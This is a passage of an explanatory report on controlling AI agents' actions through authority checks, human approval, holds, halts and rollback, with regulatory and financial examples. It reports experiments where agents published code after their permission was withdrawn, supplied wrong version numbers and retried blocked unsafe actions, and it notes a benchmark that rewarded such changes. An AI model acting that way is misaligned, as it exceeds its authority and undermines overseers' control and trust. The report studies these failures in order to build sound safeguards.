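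The check should also take version numbers from the system's own records. When it used the version number supplied by the agent, it let unsafe actions through in 4.9 per cent of decisions across three small open models. One of them, Phi-4-mini, supplied a different number from the one it had been given in 43.7 per cent of its requests. When the check used the system's own number, it let no unsafe actions through.

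More capable models cannot solve the problem alone. Santos-Grueiro ran agents, built with the LangChain toolkit, that asked a person to approve each change. The experimenter altered the underlying record after the agent's request but before the approval, and LangChain then carried out all 28 approved changes without rereading the record. The model had no turn between the alteration and the action, so it could not notice the alteration. With an added check, the software refused all 28 changes.

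In another test, Santos-Grueiro had coding agents fix a bug and publish the result, but silently withdrew permission before the publishing step. Without a permission check, the three strongest models published without authority in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests every time. They never published without authority when an atomic check was in place. Ordinary measures of success can completely miss this fault. The official scoring of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, gave agents full marks when they changed customers' accounts after losing permission.

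These experiments used test services and invented policies, so they provide little evidence of how often the fault occurs in a working bank or agency. *Permission to Retry* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failed actions, acknowledges that it did not measure what happens when real access management systems change permissions while actions are under way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that future benchmarks measure wrongly refused tasks and delay as well as the rejection of stale authority. A benchmark that did not count wrongly refused tasks would give a perfect score to a system that refused everything.

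### A record that ties the approval to the action

Separate records of an approval and an action may not prove that they belong together. Bucci and colleagues describe an unnamed deployed system that signed the authorisation and the request separately. Both signatures were sound, but an attacker could pair a valid authorisation with a different request. The designers fixed this by covering both with a single signature, so that replacing either would invalidate it.

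For agent A's transfer, a useful record would contain:

- the grant and its version;
- the payee and amount that someone approved, and those that the software paid;
- the facts that the software checked, with their values and times;
- the daily total before and after;
- the result, including the reason for any refusal.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose signed receipts along these lines. Each receipt identifies the delegation and the versions of the owner's rules and the receiving website's terms. It also includes a *hash* of the rules, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them. An auditor can later rerun the decision with the same versions and check whether the result is the same.

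This design evaluates an action before sending it to the outside system. The receipt can prove that the rules permitted a request, but not that the grant still held when the outside system acted, or that the action matched the request. Proving either of these requires the payment system to write its own record in the same step as the payment. If it writes the record afterwards, a crash in between could leave a payment with no evidence of who authorised it.

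Bucci and colleagues also want one component to decide whether an action is permitted and another to enforce the decision. If a single component does both, an investigator may be unable to tell an authorised action from one that bypassed the decision. The two components can stay separate even when the check and the action are one step. The deciding component can sign its decision, and the payment system can verify the signature and the current facts while it holds the lock. Santos-Grueiro's design works much like this and records both components' decisions.

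### When refusing does more harm than proceeding

A check can fail by returning either a clear "no" or no answer, perhaps because the grant service is down. Bucci and colleagues say most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check, and argue that the default should be to refuse. They allow exceptions for emergency access, safety-critical systems and other cases where refusing would be worse than continuing, but only if someone has designed and justified the exception.

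The choice can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that authority has lapsed, *H* the harm of acting without it, and *C* the cost of refusing an action that was in fact authorised. Proceeding is better when:

p × H < (1 − p) × C

Suppose the grant service has been silent for an hour, so *p* is 0.14 per cent on the earlier assumptions. An unauthorised £60 refund might cost the retailer the full £60, so the expected loss is about 8 pence. If refusing a valid refund costs £1 in staff time, the retailer should pay. For a £50,000 transfer to a new supplier, the expected loss is about £69. If a late payment would cost only £20, the company should wait.

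The weak point is *p*. An attacker with a stolen credential has a strong reason to disable the service that would show it has been withdrawn, and staff who discover a fraud may revoke grants and shut down systems at the same time. In either case, a revocation is more likely when the service is not responding than the average rate suggests. An exception therefore needs its own limits. The retailer might allow refunds of up to £20 each for the first 30 minutes of an outage, with a total limit of £500, and have staff review them afterwards.

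The effect of a refusal on the person affected also matters. If an agency cannot confirm its authority to cut a household's SNAP payment, refusing the cut leaves the household with its $400, but if the same check governs the monthly payment, refusal leaves the household without money for food. A broker that cannot complete its checks can safely hold back a new order, but holding back a cancellation could leave the broker with trades it no longer wants.

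Refusals can also provoke unsafe retries. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often four small models tried again:

| What the agent learned after the refusal | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
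| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The check would have to stop these retries as well, but a clear explanation leaves far fewer of them to stop.

Sometimes an action succeeds but the agent gets no reply. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that a retry can then repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If agent A's £600 payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. The daily limit would stop the second £600 payment, because the total would reach £1,200, but it would not stop a repeated payment of £300. The payment system should give each payment a unique reference and refuse to pay the same reference again.

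## Placing human approval between proposal and effect

When a payment fails a check, software can hold it for a person to decide instead of refusing it. *Human approval* is a decision by a named person to let a specific proposal take effect. Suppose a large company's agent proposes 10,000 supplier payments a day. Before anyone approves one, the company has to settle five questions:

| Question | The company's answer |
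|---|---|
| Which proposals need approval? | Payments to a new supplier, or that take a supplier's total for the week above £5,000 |
| Who approves? | An accounts supervisor who had no part in setting up the agent |
| What do they see? | The exact payee, account and amount, the original invoice, and any recent change to the account details |
| How long do they have? | Four working hours |
| What if nobody answers? | The proposal lapses, and the supervisor's deputy receives a message |

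The answers affect one another. If the company lowers the £5,000 limit, the supervisor has more payments to review and must either spend less time on each or take longer to respond.

### Approval, monitoring and review

Staff can also watch an agent while it works or examine its actions afterwards. Companies tend to call all of these "human oversight", although only approval can stop an action before it takes effect.

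| | Approval | Monitoring | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the binding moment | While the agent is working | After the binding moment |
| What the person can do | Stop this action | Stop the next one | Find errors, correct those that are still reversible, and change the grant |
| What happens if the person does nothing | The action waits or lapses, unless the grant provides otherwise | The agent carries on | The action stands |
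| Example | A doctor signs an order for lisinopril | The wearer of an insulin pump watches their glucose | Utah's physicians check renewals already sent to the pharmacy |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, used its own names for three forms of human oversight in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft of June 2026. A "human-in-the-loop" approves every decision. A "human-on-the-loop" steps in periodically or only when necessary. A "human-in-command" sets the agent's limits and manages its overall impact, and may never see an individual payment.

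Many firms have not yet needed a separate approval step. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80 per cent of 105 firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out themselves. The figures describe only the firms that answered. A firm needs to design an approval step once it lets an agent carry out actions itself.

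### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that oversight should reflect how important and risky the use is, and how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

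In the June draft's examples, a firm could require human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, and could require one or two people to authorise any transaction above a set value. It could also bar the agent from the payment system, so that a person has to make each payment. Anyone citing these examples as FSB guidance should first check that they appear in the final text. Neither version binds firms.

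The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final guidance, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change affects how a firm should relax approval. A manager who has checked a clerk's first 500 payments and found them sound can reasonably stop checking, because the clerk will be much the same person next month. But an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as the FSB acknowledges in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm that has relaxed approval because of an agent's good record should therefore restore it when the model, tools or instructions change.

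FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists more than 100 responses to the consultation. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, supported most of the draft but opposed any wording that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls and alerts may work better for low-risk uses. It wanted the FSB to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, and it rejected the phrase "synthetic employees".

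GFMA's members would have to pay the reviewers, so they unsurprisingly prefer automated controls. But the test they proposed could be stricter than simply requiring approval. A bank that obtained a signature for every payment would fail the test if the approval process never stopped a bad payment.

Some regulators also question relying on a human in the loop. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Accountability establishes who must answer for a wrong payment and gives that person a reason to prevent it, but someone still has to choose the control that prevents it.

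### Article 14 and the UK test

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
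- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. It comes close to that only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For these systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

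These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amending legislation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The United Kingdom took a different approach in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22, the data protection rule at issue in the SCHUFA case. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old rule, but people can still ask for information about a significant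 decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

The Act sets no minimum reading time or expected rate of rejection, though ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. An employer cannot assume that a decision falls outside these rules because a manager signs every rejection its software suggests. If the manager reads nothing, the decision is probably still solely automated, and the rejected applicant is entitled to the safeguards.

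### How often people catch a wrong proposal

A well-known case of rapid approval involved the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described software that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal, often as part of a large batch. Company records showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 15,000 hours it would have taken to spend three minutes on each claim.

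Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It later said that the process used simple code matching, not AI, and that it took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The first point means that any lesson for AI agents is an inference. But neither point explains how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds, and a patient whose claim is refused after treatment may still receive a bill. The 1.2-second average is strong evidence that the doctors were not deciding individual cases. It is weaker evidence that the software decided them badly, because it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

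Reviewers who take their time can also go wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing some clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on should have exposed the fault, but their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could have been due to chance.

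Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors given sound advice scored 85 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for those given the flawed advice. The trial was small, and clinicians in both studies worked from written cases, so the results do not give an error rate for a real ward.

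Green (2022) questioned the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight that most of them call for. Such policies may do harm by making a poor system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. He proposed that an agency prove its form of oversight works before adopting the system, and submit that evidence to public review.

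Later experiments support much of this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. It is less clear whether the problem is specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, which found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. Reviewers may be inclined to accept any recommendation, in which case replacing the agent with a clerk would not make approval more reliable.

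Green's critique is most convincing where an agency adds a reviewer to make up for a system it should not have bought. It is less convincing where people with time and good evidence approve a few serious actions. Even with the biased model, the clinicians in Jabbour's trial got about 62 per cent of cases right, so reviewers do catch some errors. An institution should plan for them to miss others and never treat approval as its only safeguard.

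*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not measure carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which suits code that a developer can restore but would be riskier for payments.

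### Five hundred hours a day

If a supervisor needs three minutes to review each of the company's 10,000 daily payments, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can review 120 payments, so the company needs 84 reviewers. With only 80, the backlog grows by 400 payments a day and reaches 20,000 after 50 working days. A new payment then waits about two days for review. In that time an invoice can be corrected or a supplier can change banks, so a shortage of reviewers also makes it more likely that the information behind a payment is out of date when someone reviews it.

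Even a well-staffed review can use up most of what automation saves. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database vendor MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and covers only one agent.

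The company could examine only the larger payments, take a random sample, or approve payments in batches. To compare these options, assume that 1 per cent of payments of every size are wrong, that the 500 largest account for 60 per cent of the money, and, optimistically, that a reviewer notices every wrong payment they examine.

| Arrangement | Payments examined one by one | Hours a day | Wrong payments stopped, out of 100 | Share of wrongly paid money stopped |
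|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 100% |
| Approve the 500 largest | 500 | 25 | 5 | 60% |
| Approve a random sample | 200 | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| Approve in batches of 100, at three minutes a batch | 0 | 5 | Only those that stand out in a summary | Unknown |

The threshold gives by far the best return, stopping 60 per cent of the loss for 5 per cent of the work. An agent could stay below a limit on single payments by splitting £12,000 into three payments of £4,000, so the company applies the limit to the supplier's total for the week.

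Value is a poor trigger for human approval in benefits decisions, though, because a cut of $150 a month is small for an agency but large for the household. The trigger can instead be the direction of the decision, so that software can approve a claim but a person is needed to refuse one, as in Medicare's pilot. The MongoDB executive also suggests considering how reversible and how uncertain an action is. Ordinary software should also check for warning signs, such as a new supplier or a changed bank account, so that judging uncertainty isn't left to the agent alone.

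Random sampling stops few errors, but it is the best way to learn how often the agent makes them. If 1 per cent of payments are wrong, a daily sample of 200 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a fault affects one payment in 1,000, the chance is 18 per cent on any one day and 86 per cent over ten days. The sample also covers the small payments that the threshold misses. Adding it to the threshold would bring total review time to about 35 hours a day, or six reviewers.

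Batch approval works when a single fact settles every case. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle, a manager can confirm the recall once and approve 100 refunds together. Batch approval fails when each case depends on its own evidence, as with Cigna's claims and Citigroup's pop-up warnings.

### Who approves, and what they see

In the June draft, the FSB described meaningful oversight as giving people enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A person can have some of these without the others. A junior clerk may spot an error but lack the authority to hold up a payment. A supervisor may have that authority but little incentive to use it, because of a target of 200 approvals a day. The FSB also suggested that the people who monitor a system after launch should not be the people who built it.

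Experience gives reviewers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 46 per cent.

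A second approver can help if the two work independently. If each misses one error in five, together they miss one in 25. But if both read the agent's summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and a second approver who can see the first signature may not look closely. The second approver should therefore start from the invoice and decide before learning what the first decided.

The same idea applies to a single reviewer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by having them answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants also liked them least, so a company that picks its approval screen by staff preference may choose the least effective one.

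An approval screen should show the exact action that will take effect, taken from the pending request, with the original documents beside it. The agent's explanation can come last, because a persuasive explanation of a fraudulent invoice is worse than none. The reviewer of such an invoice needs to see facts such as a change to the supplier's bank account the day before.

### Deadlines and silence

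An approval can go stale like any other grant, so it should cover one exact payment and expire soon after the payment is expected. The payment system should still run its own check.

What silence means should depend on which mistake does more harm:

| Proposal | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|
| Pay a new supplier | The proposal lapses, and the agent may submit it again |
| Cut a household's benefit | The household keeps its current payment |
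| Block a card after suspicious purchases | The block starts at once but ends after two hours unless a person confirms it |
| Give a hospital patient an urgent drug | The request goes to the doctor on call, then to a named senior doctor |

The card example shows that approval need not come before every effect. A brief block does limited harm and can prevent a theft, so the agent acts first and a person decides whether the block continues. Silence should not count as consent to something staff cannot undo, or as evidence against the person affected. Michigan's software treated unanswered questionnaires as such evidence. If many proposals lapse, the company has too few reviewers or too many triggers, and it should find out which before it extends the deadline.

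### When a person has time to act

Some engineers and traders argue that software acts too fast for people to intervene usefully when a decision becomes binding. The FSB similarly warned in its draft that an agent might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

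A router like Knight Capital's sends child orders too fast for a person to approve each one, but a person can still approve the strategy, the parent order or the limits. A person sometimes also decides at the last step, by authorising an order that the EU's required controls have blocked. This works because the software holds the order until the person answers.

Outside trading, the argument is much weaker. A SNAP household receives at least ten days' notice of a cut, the lisinopril tablet waited on the ward for four hours, and the retailer's refunds spent twenty minutes in a queue. In most cases, approval is practical if a proposal can safely wait longer than the combined time it spends in the reviewer's queue and being read. If a refund can wait twenty minutes, there is ample time for a three-minute review unless 30 others are ahead of it.

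The claims that Cigna's doctors reviewed could have waited for a proper reading, because the patients had already received their treatment. The 1.2-second reviews resulted from how the company chose to organise the work, which suggests that staffing and cost will often limit human approval before the speed of the software does.

### Signs that approval has become nominal

The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. A high approval rate is only a reason to look further, because a good agent deserves one. These signs are more telling:

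- reviewers spend less time on a case than it takes to read it;
- they approve without opening the invoice or the patient's record;
- approvals arrive in bursts, such as 40 in the last five minutes of a shift;
- the approval rate stays the same after the agent starts making more mistakes;
- rejecting a proposal takes a written explanation, while approving it takes one click;
- reviewers cannot explain a recent decision without reading out the agent's reasons;
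- nobody has ever had the authority to reject a proposal, or those who did so suffered for it;
- the log shows actions that took effect before anyone approved them.

Several of these can have innocent explanations, in the same way that many overrides of medication alerts are sound. A direct test is to plant wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. If the company plants 50 invoices with altered bank details in a month and its supervisors approve 40, they catch about one such fraud in five. The payment system must block payment of the planted invoices whatever the supervisors decide. The company should also plant different kinds of error, since a supervisor who reliably notices changed account numbers may still miss invoices for goods that did not arrive.

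## Delaying, stopping and reversing an action

Even careful supervisors approve some wrong payments, so the company also needs ways to limit and repair the damage. It has four tools:

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Delays an action before it takes effect | The needs of whoever is waiting, such as a supplier with wages to pay |
| Halt | Stops further actions | Everything already done, and anything queued in a system the halt does not reach |
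| Restoration | Returns a system to an earlier state | Effects outside that system, such as an email someone has read |
| Compensation | Offsets the first action with a new one, such as a refund | Whatever happened in between |

If a benefit is wrongly stopped and a tenant misses the rent and loses their flat, back pay will not return the flat. Similarly, cancelling an order for lisinopril does not undo a dose the patient has already taken. Restoring the patient's record to its state before the dose would make matters worse, because the next nurse would not know the patient had taken it.

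Information is just as hard to take back. If an agent emails a customer file to the wrong person and deletes its own copy, staff can recover the copy, but that person still has the file. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore does not count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. It proposes that each of an agent's tools come with a declaration of how to reverse its actions, who has authority to do so, what it costs and how long reversal remains possible.

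### Choosing how long to wait

Many intervals are unplanned results of how a system was built, like the retailer's twenty-minute refund queue, but an institution can also set one deliberately. A longer hold gives people more time to find a mistake. It also delays every correct action and makes it more likely that the grant of authority or the facts behind the decision will be out of date when the action takes effect. The hold is long enough when extending it would do more harm than it would prevent.

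The illustrative figures below are for a £20,000 payment to a new supplier. They assume that one such payment in 100 is fraudulent, that the whole sum is lost if nobody catches the fraud, and that each day the payment is late costs £20.

| Hold | Frauds caught | Average loss avoided | Cost of lateness | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | £100 | £1 | £99 |
| 1 day | 80% | £160 | £20 | £140 |
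| 4 days | 90% | £180 | £80 | £100 |

A one-day hold is best here, because holding payments for another three days catches few extra frauds. The table also makes the four-day hold look better than it is, because it omits the risk that the grant is revoked before the hold ends. At the earlier rate of one revocation in 30 days, that risk is about one in eight. Rechecking the grant on release would stop the payment, but if the payment was still needed, somebody would have to authorise it again.

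The catch rates depend on someone using the delay to check the payment, perhaps by telephoning the supplier on a number from the original contract. Holding a payment in a queue for a day without checking it makes it late but no safer. New York's seven-day pause before stopping welfare had a similar defect, because recipients could do so little in that time.

### How much is lost before a halt

When an agent is already acting wrongly, a simple formula estimates the damage:

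loss before the stop ≈ loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

At Knight Capital, the loss rate was roughly $10 million a minute.

Suppose a payment agent makes five small payments a minute, averaging £200, and one large payment of £20,000 every five minutes. It therefore sends out £5,000 a minute. At 10:00 someone corrupts the supplier list, and every payment starts going to a thief. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, eight to decide and two to halt the agent. The figures are again illustrative:

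| | No hold | One-hour hold on payments over £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments lost | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Large payments lost | £120,000 | £0, with six still waiting |
| Total | £150,000 | £30,000 |

The halt has to cover the hold queue as well as the agent, or the large payments will start going out at 11:00.

Without the hold, the company would still have lost £75,000 if it had noticed the fault in five minutes instead of 20. But a hold protects only payments that are still waiting when the halt arrives. If nobody notices for three hours, the company loses £950,000 without the hold and £710,000 with it, because only the last hour's large payments are still being held.

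The hold also delays 96 large payments by an hour each in an ordinary eight-hour day. If each delay costs £1, the hold pays for itself as long as a fault like the first one happens at least once every 1,250 working days, or about five years.

The formula suits a steady stream of small losses. It is less useful when the damage comes from one action, such as deleting a database, because staff either stop it in time or they don't. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats this as a race. Prevention succeeds only if detection and response together take less time than the harm takes to arrive. If harm and detection each arrive at random at a constant rate, independently of each other, then:

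P(prevent) = γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm)

Here α is the rate at which harm arrives, γ is the rate of detection, and m is the fixed time from detection to an effective response. The paper plots the case where α is 0.02 a second, so harm takes 50 seconds on average to arrive. If detection takes 10 seconds on average and the response takes a minute, the chance of prevention is 25 per cent. Instant detection would raise it only to 30 per cent, while cutting the response to five seconds would raise it to 75 per cent. A company in this position should therefore spend money on making decisions faster before it spends on better detection.

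Real attackers may strike when few staff are on duty, which breaks the assumption of independence. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring AI risk, also divides the expected time to containment into the time before and after detection. Its proof assumes that effective control starts at detection, which would leave out the eight minutes that staff spent deciding.

### Ten seconds or four business days

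Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer customers instant transfers in euros. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the recipient's bank to make the money available and confirm this within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to the state it would have been in without the transfer.

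Ten seconds is too short for a person to review a payment, so the regulation puts its safeguards before the transfer. The bank must compare the recipient's name with the account before the payer authorises the transfer. Customers can also set a maximum amount per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse an order that exceeds it. A payer and a bank may agree on a later time for the transfer, and the 10 seconds then start at that time. A company could use such an agreement to hold its payment agent's transfers for an hour, provided the bank lets it cancel them during that hour.

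The deadline also led legislators to change one of the banks' own checks. Banks used to compare both parties to each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. Most of the matches were false, but staff could not clear them in 10 seconds, so banks rejected the payments. Banks must now check their customers against the lists at least once a day instead of screening each instant transfer for this purpose. The check may be up to a day old when a payment is made, so banks must also repeat it as soon as a new freeze takes effect, since that is the event most likely to make it wrong.

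In the United Kingdom, a bank must usually credit the recipient by the end of the business day after it receives the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions:

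- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions.
- It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day.
- It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police, and must pay as soon as it has its answer.
- It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason by the end of the next business day, unless that would be unlawful or it suspects the payer of taking part.

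The rules cover domestic sterling payments that the payer authorised and the recipient did not initiate. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out.

These conditions make a good template for a hold because they set its purpose, its maximum length and a duty to end it early. They would not protect a company from its own agent's mistakes when no one has been dishonest. For example, if an agent pays a genuine supplier under a permission that expired an hour ago, the bank has no grounds to delay the payment, so the company needs its own hold.

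The bank must cover interest and charges that the delay causes, including a third party's late-payment fee, even if it never makes the payment. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. Some respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation warned that delays could also harm merchants, who might think a customer had cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

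Instant payment removes that uncertainty, but it encourages others to rely on the payment sooner. The Paypers' *SEPA Instant becomes the default* (2026) reports that merchants can confirm an instant payment and release goods within seconds. Once the goods have gone, taking the money back would pass the loss to the merchant.

The available figures cannot show whether faster transfers are causing the rise in fraud. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports that credit transfer fraud in the European Economic Area rose 24 per cent in 2024, to €2.5 billion. That was before EU law required banks to offer instant transfers, and the total includes slower transfers.

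The EU is moving towards longer holds for suspicious payments. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*, a new Payment Services Regulation would require providers to be able to delay them. In a 2025 negotiating note, the Council of the European Union restored a maximum delay because some member states feared banks could otherwise delay payments indefinitely. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation takes effect, so a bank should plan from the published text.

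Compensation can have a legal deadline. A fraudster tricked a Polish bank customer into revealing her login details and took about €700. The bank blamed her carelessness and refused a refund. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. It can try to recover the money from her afterwards. The only exception is where the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The refund spares the customer a long wait but does not recover the money from the thief.

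### Research on undoing what agents do

*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting an agent act and having a person check the result afterwards. Its software offered an undo function and limited the potential damage from actions that could not be undone. This approach suits a draft document better than a payment, because the person may check the payment too late to reverse it.

Later systems borrow the *saga*, a database technique from 1987. A saga breaks a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and cannot find a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system in which a language model writes the compensating steps when it plans the job. STRATUS instead keeps a list of executed actions, and a separate undo agent works backwards through it. *POLAR* objects that in both systems people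 can audit the recovery path only after the agent has acted.

A language model may also invent a cancellation that does not work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) has developers declare in advance which action undoes which. Ordinary software, instead of the model, then works backwards through a log, undoing the latest action first. The tests include jobs that fail at a late step and have no alternative, so the agent has to undo several earlier steps that succeeded.

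*Cordon* (2026) tries to avoid the need for compensation by holding back irreversible effects until it can check the whole task, including the agent's authority and other pending actions. For the trip, it would confirm that all three bookings fit together before paying for any of them. The evaluation used 45 risky workflows but only five rollback runs, so it gives more evidence about preventing bad effects than about recovering from them. Waiting for the whole task also lengthens the interval, and the hotel's price may change before the agent finds a car.

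Recovery can cause new errors. Suppose an agent uses a single-use approval to pay £600 and then crashes. If staff restore a saved copy from just before the payment, the approval looks unused and the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews two systems that address this kind of problem. ACRFence records irreversible effects and checks that record during restoration. Planarian restores local data and runs recorded compensating actions for remote changes, which helps only if those actions exist and succeed. Neither system removes the need to compare the agent's records with the bank's.

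A compensating action also needs authority. In the retailer's case, staff had until 17:00 to recall the £60 refund, but the agent had lost its permission at noon. Unless the grant gives someone else the power to recall payments, withdrawing the agent's permission, which is meant to limit the damage, could prevent anyone from repairing it. Researchers have hardly studied this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running, found only 27 that offered any way to roll back an action. It found none that measured how well an agent's external effects could be rolled back after the agent's authority had lapsed.

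### Testing a stop before relying on it

A stop button may do much less than its label suggests. *Airlock* (2026) compares widely used software for building and connecting agents:

| Software | What an operator can stop | What happens to work in progress |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol for communication between agents | One task at a time | The agent attempts to cancel, "but success is not guaranteed" |
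| MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools | A request or a task | The tool may ignore the message and carry on |
| CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents | Nothing directly, though time limits apply | Reviews run after the action |
| Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit | A group of agents, as an experimental feature | Agents that already have their messages continue |

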